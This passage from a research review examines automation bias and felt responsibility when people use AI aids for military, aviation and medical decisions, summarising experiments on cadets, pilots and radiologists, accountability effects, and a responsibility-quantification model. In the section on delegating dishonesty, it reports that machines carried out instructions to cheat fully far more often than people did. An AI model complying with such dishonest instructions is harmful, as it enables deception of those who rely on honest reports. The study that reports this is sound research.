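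The clips were harder than participants thought. When clear footage showed a person in military clothing with a wrong label, participants had an estimated 94 percent chance of deciding correctly if the person carried a rifle, but 32 percent if the person carried an unusually shaped camera. Most participants would therefore have shot someone holding a camera. A correct label might have prevented some of these mistakes, but the analysis only estimated the average effect of labels across armed and unarmed people, so it could have missed a benefit limited to the camera clips. Participants were highly confident even when they were wrong. People may ignore an AI system when a decision feels easy, even if they have misread the scene and need its help.

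### Moral advice from a robot

An AI system could also advise on what to do once the facts are known. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in simulated command exercises. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21. The adviser helped them gather intelligence, assess threats and validate targets.

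At the end, cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice, from five options. These ranged from losing all the soldiers (about six million) and no civilians to losing all the civilians (about four million) and no soldiers. Cadets made a first choice, then chose again after their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths. They made a third choice after the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead.

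After the initial advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). When the adviser reversed its position, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 ended up with their original answer. The sample is too small to show that the robot and the human had the same influence, because the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction.

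Every cadet received advice, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their answer simply because someone asked again. The cadets also all received the advice in the same order. The second recommendation may have had such a strong effect because it was closer to what most cadets already believed. About a third of the cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their original choice, and only one cadet finished with a choice that protected them less.

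Few cadets said they were simply following the adviser. Some rejected moral advice from a machine, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who followed the robot usually gave the number of lives saved as their reason. They could check that number because the options listed the expected deaths, but they could not determine from any figure whether a civilian's life should count for more than a soldier's. A change of mind is therefore evidence that the advice was persuasive, but not necessarily an error.

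### Whether people can check the advice

People relied on AI advice much more in a simulated drone-warfare task with civilian participants than in the aircraft and video experiments. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each one marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had shown enemies, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes, and it agreed or disagreed with participants at random.

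In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their answers 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in these cases fell from 72 percent to 54 percent. In an online experiment with 423 people, the reversal rate was 67 percent. Participants who changed their minds had been less confident at the start than those who did not. Participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian than a judgement that someone was an enemy.

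| Experiment | What participants could check | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Kahn and colleagues, cadets** | Visible features of the aircraft | Followed about 8% of wrong AI advice |
| **Kahn and colleagues, civilians** | The same features, with less skill | Followed about 18% of wrong AI advice |
| **Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues** | The person on the screen | No significant effect |
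| **Tossell and colleagues** | Expected deaths, but not which lives to put first | 48% changed their choice |
| **Holbrook and colleagues** | Nothing, because the symbol had gone | Reversed 58% and 67% of answers when the robot disagreed |

These percentages are not directly comparable. The West Point figures include rounds in which people had already chosen the wrong answer, while Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the AI disagreed with the participant. If participants at West Point were as accurate in the easier rounds as during practice, cadets gave in to about 10 percent of the wrong advice that contradicted them and civilians to about 35 percent. Both rates are still well below those in the drone task.

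Task difficulty explains only part of this difference. In the nine-country survey, switching was just 3.5 percentage points higher in harder rounds. The Australian cadets decided correctly 78 percent of the time with clear footage and 69 percent with blurred footage, and participants in the drone task were initially right 72 and 65 percent of the time. The two tasks were about equally hard, yet the advice had no detectable effect on the cadets and reversed most of the drone participants' disputed answers. The cadets could keep looking at the person while they decided, whereas the drone participants had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second.

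Other differences could have contributed. The drone participants were civilians, the robot spoke to most of them, and it contradicted them directly after they had answered. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same soldiers the same aid and vary only whether they could look again.

The stakes may also affect whether people follow AI advice. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that found strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Explanations from the AI reduced this aversion. But some of the reluctance may be justified, because people should need stronger grounds for following advice when a wrong strike would do more harm.

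The officer on the warship has ten seconds to decide from a radar track, without seeing the aircraft. This situation is more like the drone task than like studying a silhouette, so the low rate of automation bias at West Point may be a poor guide to what this officer would do.

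## Experiments on whether being held accountable makes operators check the machine

A volunteer who follows bad advice in an experiment usually faces few consequences, but the officer on the warship would have to explain the decision to superiors and perhaps to an inquiry. Expecting to do so might make the officer look for more evidence before accepting a label, favour whichever choice is easier to defend, or behave no differently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias appears to vary with accountability as well as with the task and the interface. The most direct tests are still two linked studies by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, one with airline pilots and one with students, and their results differed.

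### Students with an imperfect aid

The students worked on a desktop flight simulation that NASA had developed. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on related experiments. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when a gauge or a point on the map needed a response and which button to press. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. In 100 events, the aid failed to prompt a needed response six times and gave a wrong instruction another six times.

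In one experiment with 80 students, those who used the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while those working without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. The aid still raised correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100, so it was worth having on a task where every error counted the same.

Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors. Their agreement correlated at 0.44 with missing events and at 0.66 with following wrong instructions. But they answered the questionnaire after the task, so some may have been describing how they had just behaved.

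Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that students they held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable.

Other experiments in Skitka's report suggest how this might work. When people read scenarios that gave an aid's recommendation, a gauge reading and the reliability of each, they showed no general preference for the aid and tended to follow the more reliable source. Students in the flight task had therefore probably followed wrong instructions because they didn't look at the gauges, rather than because they looked and still believed the aid. If accountability makes people check the gauges, it can help them tell right advice from wrong.

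### Pilots who felt accountable and pilots who were told they were

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether accountability made 25 airline pilots more likely to check the automation. The pilots flew simulated flights in a cockpit with electronic displays, and the researchers planted failures in the automation. Pilots missed more than half of the failures that the automation did not report, and nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

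Pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance, and for how they worked with the automation, were significantly more likely to double-check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an early report on both groups, likewise found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

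One plausible but incomplete explanation for the different results is that airline pilots already feel accountable, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. A student working for course credit has much less reason to care until someone asks for an explanation. But the pilots differed in how accountable they said they felt, so some could have felt more accountable, and their error rates left plenty of room for improvement.

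The sample may also have been too small. With 25 pilots in two roughly equal groups, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. Few instructions have an effect that large. The most successful training in Skitka's report reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed by about 0.75 standard deviations. The experiment with pilots had less than an even chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it does not show that accountability fails with professionals.

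The link between feeling accountable and checking is also weak evidence that one causes the other. The researchers found it after the fact, not by randomly assigning pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both check their instruments and describe themselves as accountable, in which case persuading a careless pilot to feel accountable might change nothing. Pilots who had just caught a failure may also have been more likely to call themselves accountable. The pilots' reports of their own decisions were not entirely reliable, since many "remembered" seeing cues that were typical of such an emergency but had not been there.

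### Answering for the outcome or for how one decided

Under outcome accountability, a reviewer asks whether the aircraft was really hostile, while under process accountability the reviewer asks what the officer compared the machine's label with before accepting it. The difference is large when the machine is usually right. If an officer accepts every label without checking and 19 in 20 are correct, a reviewer who looks at outcomes will find fault with only one decision in 20, while a reviewer who looks at the process could find fault with all 20. Reviewing outcomes also penalises an officer who checked carefully but was unlucky.

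Much of the theory comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose experiments in the 1980s involved no automation. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) summarises several of them. People who expected to justify their judgements gave less weight to whatever they had learned first, and were less likely to explain other people's behaviour by character while ignoring circumstances. When they expected to justify an opinion to someone with a different one, they either changed it or thought about it in a more complex way.

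Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and found that accountability does not always improve thinking. It works best when people learn of it before they form an opinion, do not know what their audience thinks, and believe that the audience cares about how they decide. People who have already committed to a position tend to defend it, and people who know what the audience wants tend to provide it. A captain who often praises the identification system may therefore give a junior officer a reason to accept its labels without checking. In a direct comparison in 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people's probability judgements improved when they had to justify their process, but not when they were accountable for the outcome.

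Accountability for accuracy reduced errors in the student experiment, which seems to contradict this, because it is closer to outcome accountability. But the gauges in that task were always right, so a student who wanted to be accurate only had to look at them. The officer has no instrument that is always right, and could care more about the outcome without knowing which evidence to seek in ten seconds, before the ship fires.

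### Later tests of accountability

Few researchers have repeated these experiments. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) comes closest to a military setting. Fifty-two students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60 or 80 percent reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Accountability may therefore matter most when the aid is poor and people have to rely on their own search. The experiment spread the students over four combinations of reliability and accountability, so the result needs repeating with a larger sample.

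In the earlier experiments the researcher was present as an authority figure, which could have made people more compliant. Wilkins removed that influence. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half were told that they would be interviewed afterwards, and half that the game was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in both partners' scores, but not in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, also reported that accountability made people share more in a 40-person task.

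Wilkins's result is almost the reverse of the pilots', because the instruction changed what people did without measurably changing how accountable they said they felt. However, feeling prepared to justify a decision may be a poor measure of accountability, since a player who expects no questions can still feel prepared. Sharing with a partner is also a different task from catching its mistakes, and sharing more with a faulty partner would be harmful.

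### Reminding people of their responsibility or warning them of errors

Organisations often remind people that the decision is theirs, which is weaker than requiring them to explain it. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some received only general information about the system, others also learned that it could make errors, and a third group learned that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who had the error warning checked the system's recommendations more intensively than those with only general information. The reminder of responsibility had no such effect, which surprised the researchers. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

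This suggests that a line in a manual making the operator responsible will not by itself lead to more checking. It does not refute the student study of 2000, because a person can accept responsibility for a decision in principle and still expect nobody to ask about it.

Skitka's report describes a similar comparison of 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they must. They told a third group to check and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's improvement was statistically significant. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference. Neither did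 having a second crew member, even though the researchers had told both students in each pair that they were responsible for monitoring.

None of these measures reduced omission errors. A wrong instruction gives the operator something to check, but to catch an event the aid has missed, the operator must keep watching the instruments without a prompt. This is much harder to sustain than a habit of checking instructions.

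Recent experiments support warning people about errors. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked students to classify tissue samples for an invented disease by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. In an experiment with 175 students, some read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time and others that it was right 80 percent of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but students who read the first were less likely to follow wrong suggestions. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. In a third, the warning gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than people without it. Participants could see the right answer in the image, so a warning may help even less when the operator has little independent evidence.

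These warnings may simply have made people reject more advice of every kind. Kupfer and colleagues' result is more encouraging because their warning increased checking.

Rewards are another way to make people think before they accept advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes systematic over-reliance partly to the incentives in AI-assisted work. In its experiment, dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance and improved the combined performance of people and AI, but static ones led participants to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. Process accountability could go wrong in the same way. If a navy requires officers to record two checks before they accept a label, some will learn to fill in the record without checking properly.

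### Following the machine because it is easier to defend

An officer who wrongly overrides the system has to explain why he or she knew better than a tested machine, while one who wrongly follows it can point to the label. The earlier threshold calculation showed that punishing officers only for rejecting correct labels can lead them to fire on labels that are more likely to be wrong than right. Accountability of this kind would increase reliance on the system instead of checking.

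The clearest evidence for such defensive reliance comes from medicine. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and say whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The first time they had no AI. On the other three occasions they saw results that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI program's, including 12 wrong ones. In one of these sessions the radiologists believed the results would not be saved. In the other two they believed the results would stay on file, and in the last of these a box also outlined any area the AI had marked as suspicious. The table gives their errors on the 12 cases where the AI was wrong.

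| | Recommended a scan for a patient without cancer | Failed to recommend a scan for a patient with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| **AI result deleted** | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| **AI result kept** | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| **AI result kept, with a box** | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Without the box, radiologists recommended more unnecessary scans when the AI's result stayed on file. They also missed more cancers, but only the increase in unnecessary scans was statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems safer for legal liability when anyone could later see a disagreement.

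The effect was small compared with that of the wrong advice, which raised both error rates by more than 20 percentage points even when the radiologists expected the AI's result to be deleted. The analysis covers only five radiologists, because the researchers excluded one who had seen through the cover story. Five people reading eight scans each make 40 decisions, so the significant difference corresponds to about two unnecessary scans. The radiologists also faced no real lawsuit. The experiment shows that defensive reliance is plausible but provides little evidence of how common or strong it is.

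Accountable people may also follow a machine because they expect their audience to respect it. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue that managers who must report to an outside party may consider how that party will value an algorithm's advice. They note that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. This matches Lerner and Tetlock's finding that people tend to conform when they know what their audience wants.

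There seems to be no comparable experiment with pilots or officers, who may face stronger pressure because recorders log much of what they and their systems do. The audit trail that Filler recommends would also show every time an officer disagreed with the machine. The effect probably depends on which decisions superiors examine. If they examine only overrides, an officer can avoid questions by agreeing with the machine. If they also examine a random sample of accepted labels, including correct ones, and ask what the officer had checked, an officer can no longer safely agree without checking.

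## Experiments on whether operators feel responsible for what they do with a machine

An officer who accepts a label has to answer for the shooting whether or not he or she feels responsible for it. Feeling responsible could still affect how carefully the officer decides, since the airline pilots who felt accountable were also more likely to double-check the automation. Psychologists have studied this feeling by asking people how responsible they feel and by estimating their sense of agency indirectly, from how they perceive time.

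### Intentional binding

When people press a key and a tone follows a moment later, they tend to judge the interval to be shorter than it was. They underestimate it more if they pressed the key deliberately than if something else moved their finger. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported this effect in 2002 and called it intentional binding. If a tone comes 500 milliseconds after a keypress and the participant estimates 380, the binding is 120 milliseconds. Researchers usually interpret stronger binding as a stronger sense of agency.

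This measure is appealing because participants are unlikely to realise what their answers reveal. Someone who wants to seem conscientious can exaggerate how responsible they feel when asked to rate it, but would not know which estimate of a time interval would give that impression.

Psychologists disagree about whether binding measures agency. Marc Buehner argued in 2012 that binding comes from perceiving a cause rather than from intending an action, because people also perceived a shorter interval when a machine pressed the button. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found similar binding in people who only watched a virtual hand press a button. In some experiments, binding also doesn't match how responsible people say they feel. The two may reflect different parts of the experience of acting, or binding may be a poor measure of that experience. Attention also affects estimates of time,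 so a difference of a few dozen milliseconds between two tasks could mean only that one was more absorbing.

### Agency and the level of autopilot

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) was among the first studies to use binding to study automation. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated flight and had to change heading when another aircraft appeared on their path. The system always detected the conflict, but its share of the remaining work varied.

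| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest** | Person | Person | Person |
| **Second** | System | Person | Person |
| **Third** | System | System | Person |
| **Highest** | System | System | System |

After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the time between engaging the command and a message about whether it had resolved the conflict. After each block of nine trials, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvres. With each increase in automation, participants estimated longer intervals and gave lower ratings.

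The three lower levels are the most useful to compare, because participants ended each of those trials with the same keypress. Their sense of agency seems to have weakened because the system had done more of the work beforehand. An officer who only presses a button to accept a label is in much the same position as participants at the third level. The result for full automation is harder to interpret, because participants timed the interval from a green light and a sound rather than their own action.

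Berberian and colleagues also found that binding and the ratings changed together, with an average correlation of −0.84 between the perceived interval and the rating. This is weaker support for binding than it looks, because each person's correlation came from only four pairs of numbers, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly. The experiment did not test whether people who felt less in control supervised the aircraft less well.

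### Cadets deciding whether to attack

A team working with Belgium's Royal Military Academy has used both measures to study decisions about force. In the pilot study *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) had 31 cadets play drone operators. The cadets saw a grid that resembled a radar display, with 100 groups of ten allied soldiers and at most one enemy. An enemy left alone would kill five allies. Attacking would kill the enemy, but in the morally hard cases it also carried a 10 to 50 percent risk of killing 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby. With 20 allies at a 30 percent risk, for example, attacking would kill six allies on average, one more than holding fire. In the easy cases there was either no enemy or no ally close enough to be at risk.

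In one block of trials, cadets had only a marker showing the area at risk. In another they also had a gauge of the expected losses, and in a third they had a recommendation to attack or not. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility for their decisions at an average of 84 with only the marker, 72 with the gauge and 59 with the recommendation. Binding did not change significantly with the amount of help.

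The main experiment followed in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). Military cadets again played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, based on whether enemies were present and the risk of collateral damage. They completed one block without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. Each block included morally hard cases and two kinds of easy ones.

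The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally hard cases. Cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI than when they worked alone, whether the AI urged them to attack or was cautious. However, binding was significantly stronger in the hard cases than in the easy ones, which the researchers interpret as a stronger sense of agency.

These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The drop in felt responsibility comes from comparing work with and without AI, and the rise in binding comes from comparing hard and easy cases. A cadet could feel most in control when a case demands a real choice, with or without an AI, and still attribute part of every decision to the AI when it gives advice. The rise in binding therefore does not mean that AI strengthened the cadets' sense of agency.

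The two measures may also capture different things. People rating their responsibility can consider who advised them and what others would expect of them, whereas binding is supposed to reflect the more basic experience of having acted. A cadet may have a vivid sense of having launched the attack and still believe the AI shares responsibility for it.

The binding result is less trustworthy than the ratings. In the pilot study, binding was weaker in the hard cases, at 119 milliseconds against 147 and 146 in the two kinds of easy case. Salatino and colleagues suggest that cadets may have distanced themselves from decisions that could kill allies, since people tend to claim more agency over good outcomes than bad ones. They also acknowledge that a software flaw may have distributed short and long delays unevenly between the types of case. In a block with 15 hard cases, replacing one 200-millisecond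 delay with one of 800 would raise the average delay by 40 milliseconds, more than the difference they found. Random imbalances should mostly cancel out over 31 cadets, so the flaw may not explain the result.

Cadets may also differ from other people in how orders affect them. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* compared junior cadets with civilian students as they gave electric shocks to another person, either by choice or under orders. Orders affected perceived intervals differently in the two groups. Results from cadets, who are learning to give and follow orders, may therefore not apply to civilian airline pilots.

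### Felt responsibility under time pressure

In a follow-up study, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. The scenarios now included civilians and infrastructure as well as allies. Participants worked with and without AI recommendations, which came after they had reviewed the scenario. After each decision, they saw a picture of its outcome and rated how responsible they felt, again from −100 to 100.

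| Condition | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 75.2 |
| **With AI** | 69.1 |
| **15 seconds to decide** | 73.3 |
| **4 seconds to decide** | 70.8 |

Both differences were statistically significant but small, at about 6 and 2.5 points on a 200-point scale. Time pressure lowered ratings most in the morally hard cases, from 73.8 to 70.3. Participants still felt largely responsible in every condition.

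Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI, but the only significant effect they report on how often participants attacked was that of the type of case. Participants attacked in 96 percent of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 60 percent of hard cases and 2 percent of cases where they clearly should have held fire. The experiment provides evidence that people feel slightly less responsible when hurried, but not that they follow the AI more.

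In all three of these experiments, people felt less responsible when a machine helped them, which makes this finding firmer than any of those about binding. The lower ratings may be accurate, since cadets do contribute less to the result if an AI changes what they do. To check this, researchers need to measure how much the person and the machine each contributed.

### Calculating the operator's share of an outcome

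*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes measuring a person's causal responsibility as the share of the outcome that the machine's output leaves undetermined. The share is zero if an observer who knows the output can always predict what the person will do, and 100 percent if the output does not help predict it.

They measure unpredictability with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a variable X takes each of its values with probability p, its entropy is

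H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p.

A choice that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the machine's classification and X the person's decision, which the system carries out. The person's responsibility is then

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the decision once the classification is known, and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two together.

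Suppose the warship's system labels half of all contacts hostile, and the officer follows 90 percent of the hostile labels and 90 percent of the rest. H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit, and H(X, Y) is about 1.47 bits. The officer's share is (1.47 − 1) / 1, or about 47 percent. Other rates of agreement give the following shares.

| Labels the officer follows | Officer's share |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 100% |
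| **90%** | 47% |
| **99%** | 8% |
| **100%** | 0% |

The top row shows that a high share does not imply good judgement. An officer who ignored the labels and tossed a coin would agree with half of them and be 100 percent responsible by this measure. In the bottom row, an officer who carefully checked every label and found them all correct would have the same low share as one who accepted every label without looking. The measure describes what a person adds to the machine's output, not how much work the person did or whether they would have stopped a bad attack.

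The share does not reflect the stakes of each decision either. An officer who overrode one label in 1,000 would have a share of only about 1 percent, even if that one override saved an airliner. The share is an average over many decisions, so it cannot determine who was responsible for a particular shooting. It also leaves out the captain's earlier decision to switch the system on.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies targets and needs a person to authorise or abort each attack. They assumed that the person is rational, knows how good the machine is and has independent information about the target. Even though the person had the final say, the person's share of responsibility fell below 20 percent when the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, measured by d′. The share was close to zero when the machine was three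 times as good. Leaving time aside, it made no difference whether the weapon waited for approval or fired unless someone vetoed it.

The person's share rises again if the machine's designers weigh the two kinds of error very differently from the operator. An officer who considers shooting down an airliner far worse than the designers did should rely less on the system's labels, even if the system identifies aircraft much better than the officer does. If the machine is three times as good as the person, such a disagreement could raise the person's share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

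Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because the person may be formally in charge but have almost no effect on the outcome. They warn that people in this position may face unfair liability and blame themselves for harm they did little to cause. Their argument is close to the responsibility-gap argument but adds a numerical measure of the person's responsibility. The measure depends on stable conditions and on knowing how often each kind of error occurs, which is difficult in combat. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the model, also calls for work on more complex automation.

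### Comparing calculated, actual and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people's behaviour and feelings match the model. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

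For half of the students, the researchers made the lengths of good and defective items overlap more, which gave these students a lower d′ (1 instead of 2.3). Every student worked with a poor system, which classified 69 percent of items correctly, and a good one, which classified 87 percent correctly. The researchers calculated each student's ideal share from the model and the actual share from the student's decisions. They measured felt responsibility with three questions, answered on a scale from 1 to 7, about how much the student had contributed.

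| Student's ability | System | Calculated share | Actual share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| **Low** | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| **High** | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| **High** | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students contributed less, and felt that they contributed less, when the system was better. The largest discrepancy was among low-ability students with the good system, who should have contributed 12 percent but contributed 46 percent. They overestimated themselves and overrode the system too often, and taking more responsibility in this sense made their decisions worse. They achieved a d′ of 2.0 with the system's help, but would have achieved 2.3 by always following it.

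A second experiment gave 30 low-ability students two good systems. One weighed errors the same way the students' pay did. The other was more cautious and caught almost every defect, but about half of its red lights were false alarms. The model predicted that the students' share would be 12 percent with the matching system and 73 percent with the cautious one. The actual shares were 43 and 85 percent, and the students' rating of their own contribution rose from 2.3 to 4.2. Students sensibly relied less on the system whose priorities differed from theirs, and they were aware of it.

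Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the average contribution people felt they had made correlated at 0.94 with their average actual share. This suggests that people who report less responsibility when working with a good machine can be largely right about their causal role, and the Belgian cadets may have been too. But six group averages can correlate strongly even if individuals judge themselves poorly. Students' ratings also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed, so an operator who overestimates a system may feel less responsible than their actual share warrants.

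Douer and Meyer measured views on accountability separately from contribution by asking whether a person using the system remains responsible for the classification. In the first experiment, low-ability students rated their own contribution with the good system at 2.5, but their average agreement that the person remains responsible was 4.3, slightly above the midpoint. They seem to have recognised that someone can contribute little to a result and still have to answer for it. A classification task with small prizes is very different from a decision to kill, so it is uncertain whether officers would judge themselves as accurately.

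### The interface as a moral buffer

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that an interface can act as a moral buffer, which lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. Its two main sources are distance from the victim and the appearance that the computer made the decision.

To show the effects of distance, Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. About 35 percent refused to continue when the victim was in another room and out of contact, and 70 percent refused when the victim was close by. An officer who launches a missile from 1,000 miles away likewise sees little of the suffering it causes. Cummings adds that a cheerful design can make operators more detached, and criticises a military planning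 tool that used a cartoon dog for its help feature.

Operators can also see the computer as an agent that makes its own decisions. Pilots ask of their flight computers, "What is it doing?" Researchers who interviewed 29 computer science students found that even people who understood computers held the machines at least partly responsible for errors. If a system is usually right, users may follow its advice by default and come to treat it as a legitimate authority. Cummings gives the example of APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but an overworked doctor might begin to feel that the computer had decided to end life support.

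Filler similarly warns that commanders may use machines as a pretext for giving up responsibility for judgement. He considers this the most pressing ethical danger, ahead of machines acquiring moral standing of their own. He thinks competition with China adds to the pressure, because armed forces may come to see hesitation as a strategic weakness.

The evidence for these arguments about what could happen is mostly indirect. Milgram's participants had no computer to blame, so his results support the argument about distance but not the one about automation. Tossell and colleagues cite research in which people obeyed robots in positions of authority about as much as they obeyed humans, which gives some support to the idea that people may treat a machine as an authority. The Belgian experiments show that people feel less responsible with an AI, but if the AI acts as a moral buffer, they should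 also be less careful about causing harm.

The pilot study by Salatino and colleagues is a partial test. As cadets received more help, their felt responsibility fell from 84 to 59, but their rate of attack did not change significantly. They chose the option with the lowest expected losses in 96 percent of trials with the recommendation and 93 percent with the gauge, so cadets who felt less responsible made slightly better decisions by that standard. But the system always recommended the option with the lowest expected losses, so the experiment could not show whether these cadets would have followed bad advice. The aggressive and conservative AIs in the 2025 experiment influenced decisions, though cadets may have found their input persuasive without using it as an excuse.

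### Delegating dishonesty to a machine

Experiments with the general public provide clearer evidence that people sometimes use machines to avoid the moral discomfort of a choice. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), Americans privately observed ten die rolls and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported, so they could earn more by lying. In one experiment with 597 participants, some reported the rolls themselves and others had to delegate the reporting to a machine.

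| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| **Reported the rolls themselves** | About 95% |
| **Told the machine what to report for each roll** | About 75% |
| **Chose example data to train the machine** | About 50% |
| **Set a dial between accuracy and profit** | About 15% |

The results were very similar in a second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate. People cheated most when they could get the machine to lie without telling it exactly how. But the machine may matter less than the vagueness of the instruction. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that participants asked for more cheating from machines than from people. Machines were, however, much more likely than people to carry out instructions to cheat fully.

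*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* found a similar pattern when people divided money with someone else. Those who involved an AI gave the other person significantly less, and people who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. They may have chosen the AI because it let them feel less responsible, or described it as responsible to justify having used it.

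Taking a few cents is very different from killing someone, and these participants had no training, chain of command or prospect of an inquiry. The closest military parallel is how specific an order is. A commander who tells a system to protect the ship leaves it more to decide than one who lists which types of target it may attack and where. Specific orders make it harder for commanders to avoid thinking about whom the system might kill, but researchers would have to test commanders to learn whether they give vague orders to avoid thinking about it.

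## What pilots and officers say in surveys and interviews

Few senior officers or airline captains have time for a laboratory experiment, but many will answer a questionnaire. Surveys and interviews therefore reach people who were absent from most of the experiments, including officers who may soon decide which AI systems their forces use. Their answers show what they say they would trust, which may differ from what they would do.

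### A survey experiment at the US war colleges

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The US military draws its generals and admirals from officers like these. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, according to Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. They were a convenience sample, so they do not represent the US military or even its senior officers.

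The survey used a conjoint design, a method that market researchers use to find out how much each feature of a product matters to buyers. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army uses in a large war against a peer adversary. Every description gave a value for each of nine features:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes or collecting intelligence
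- the precision
- the degree of autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of US soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission
- the regulation (none, US or international)
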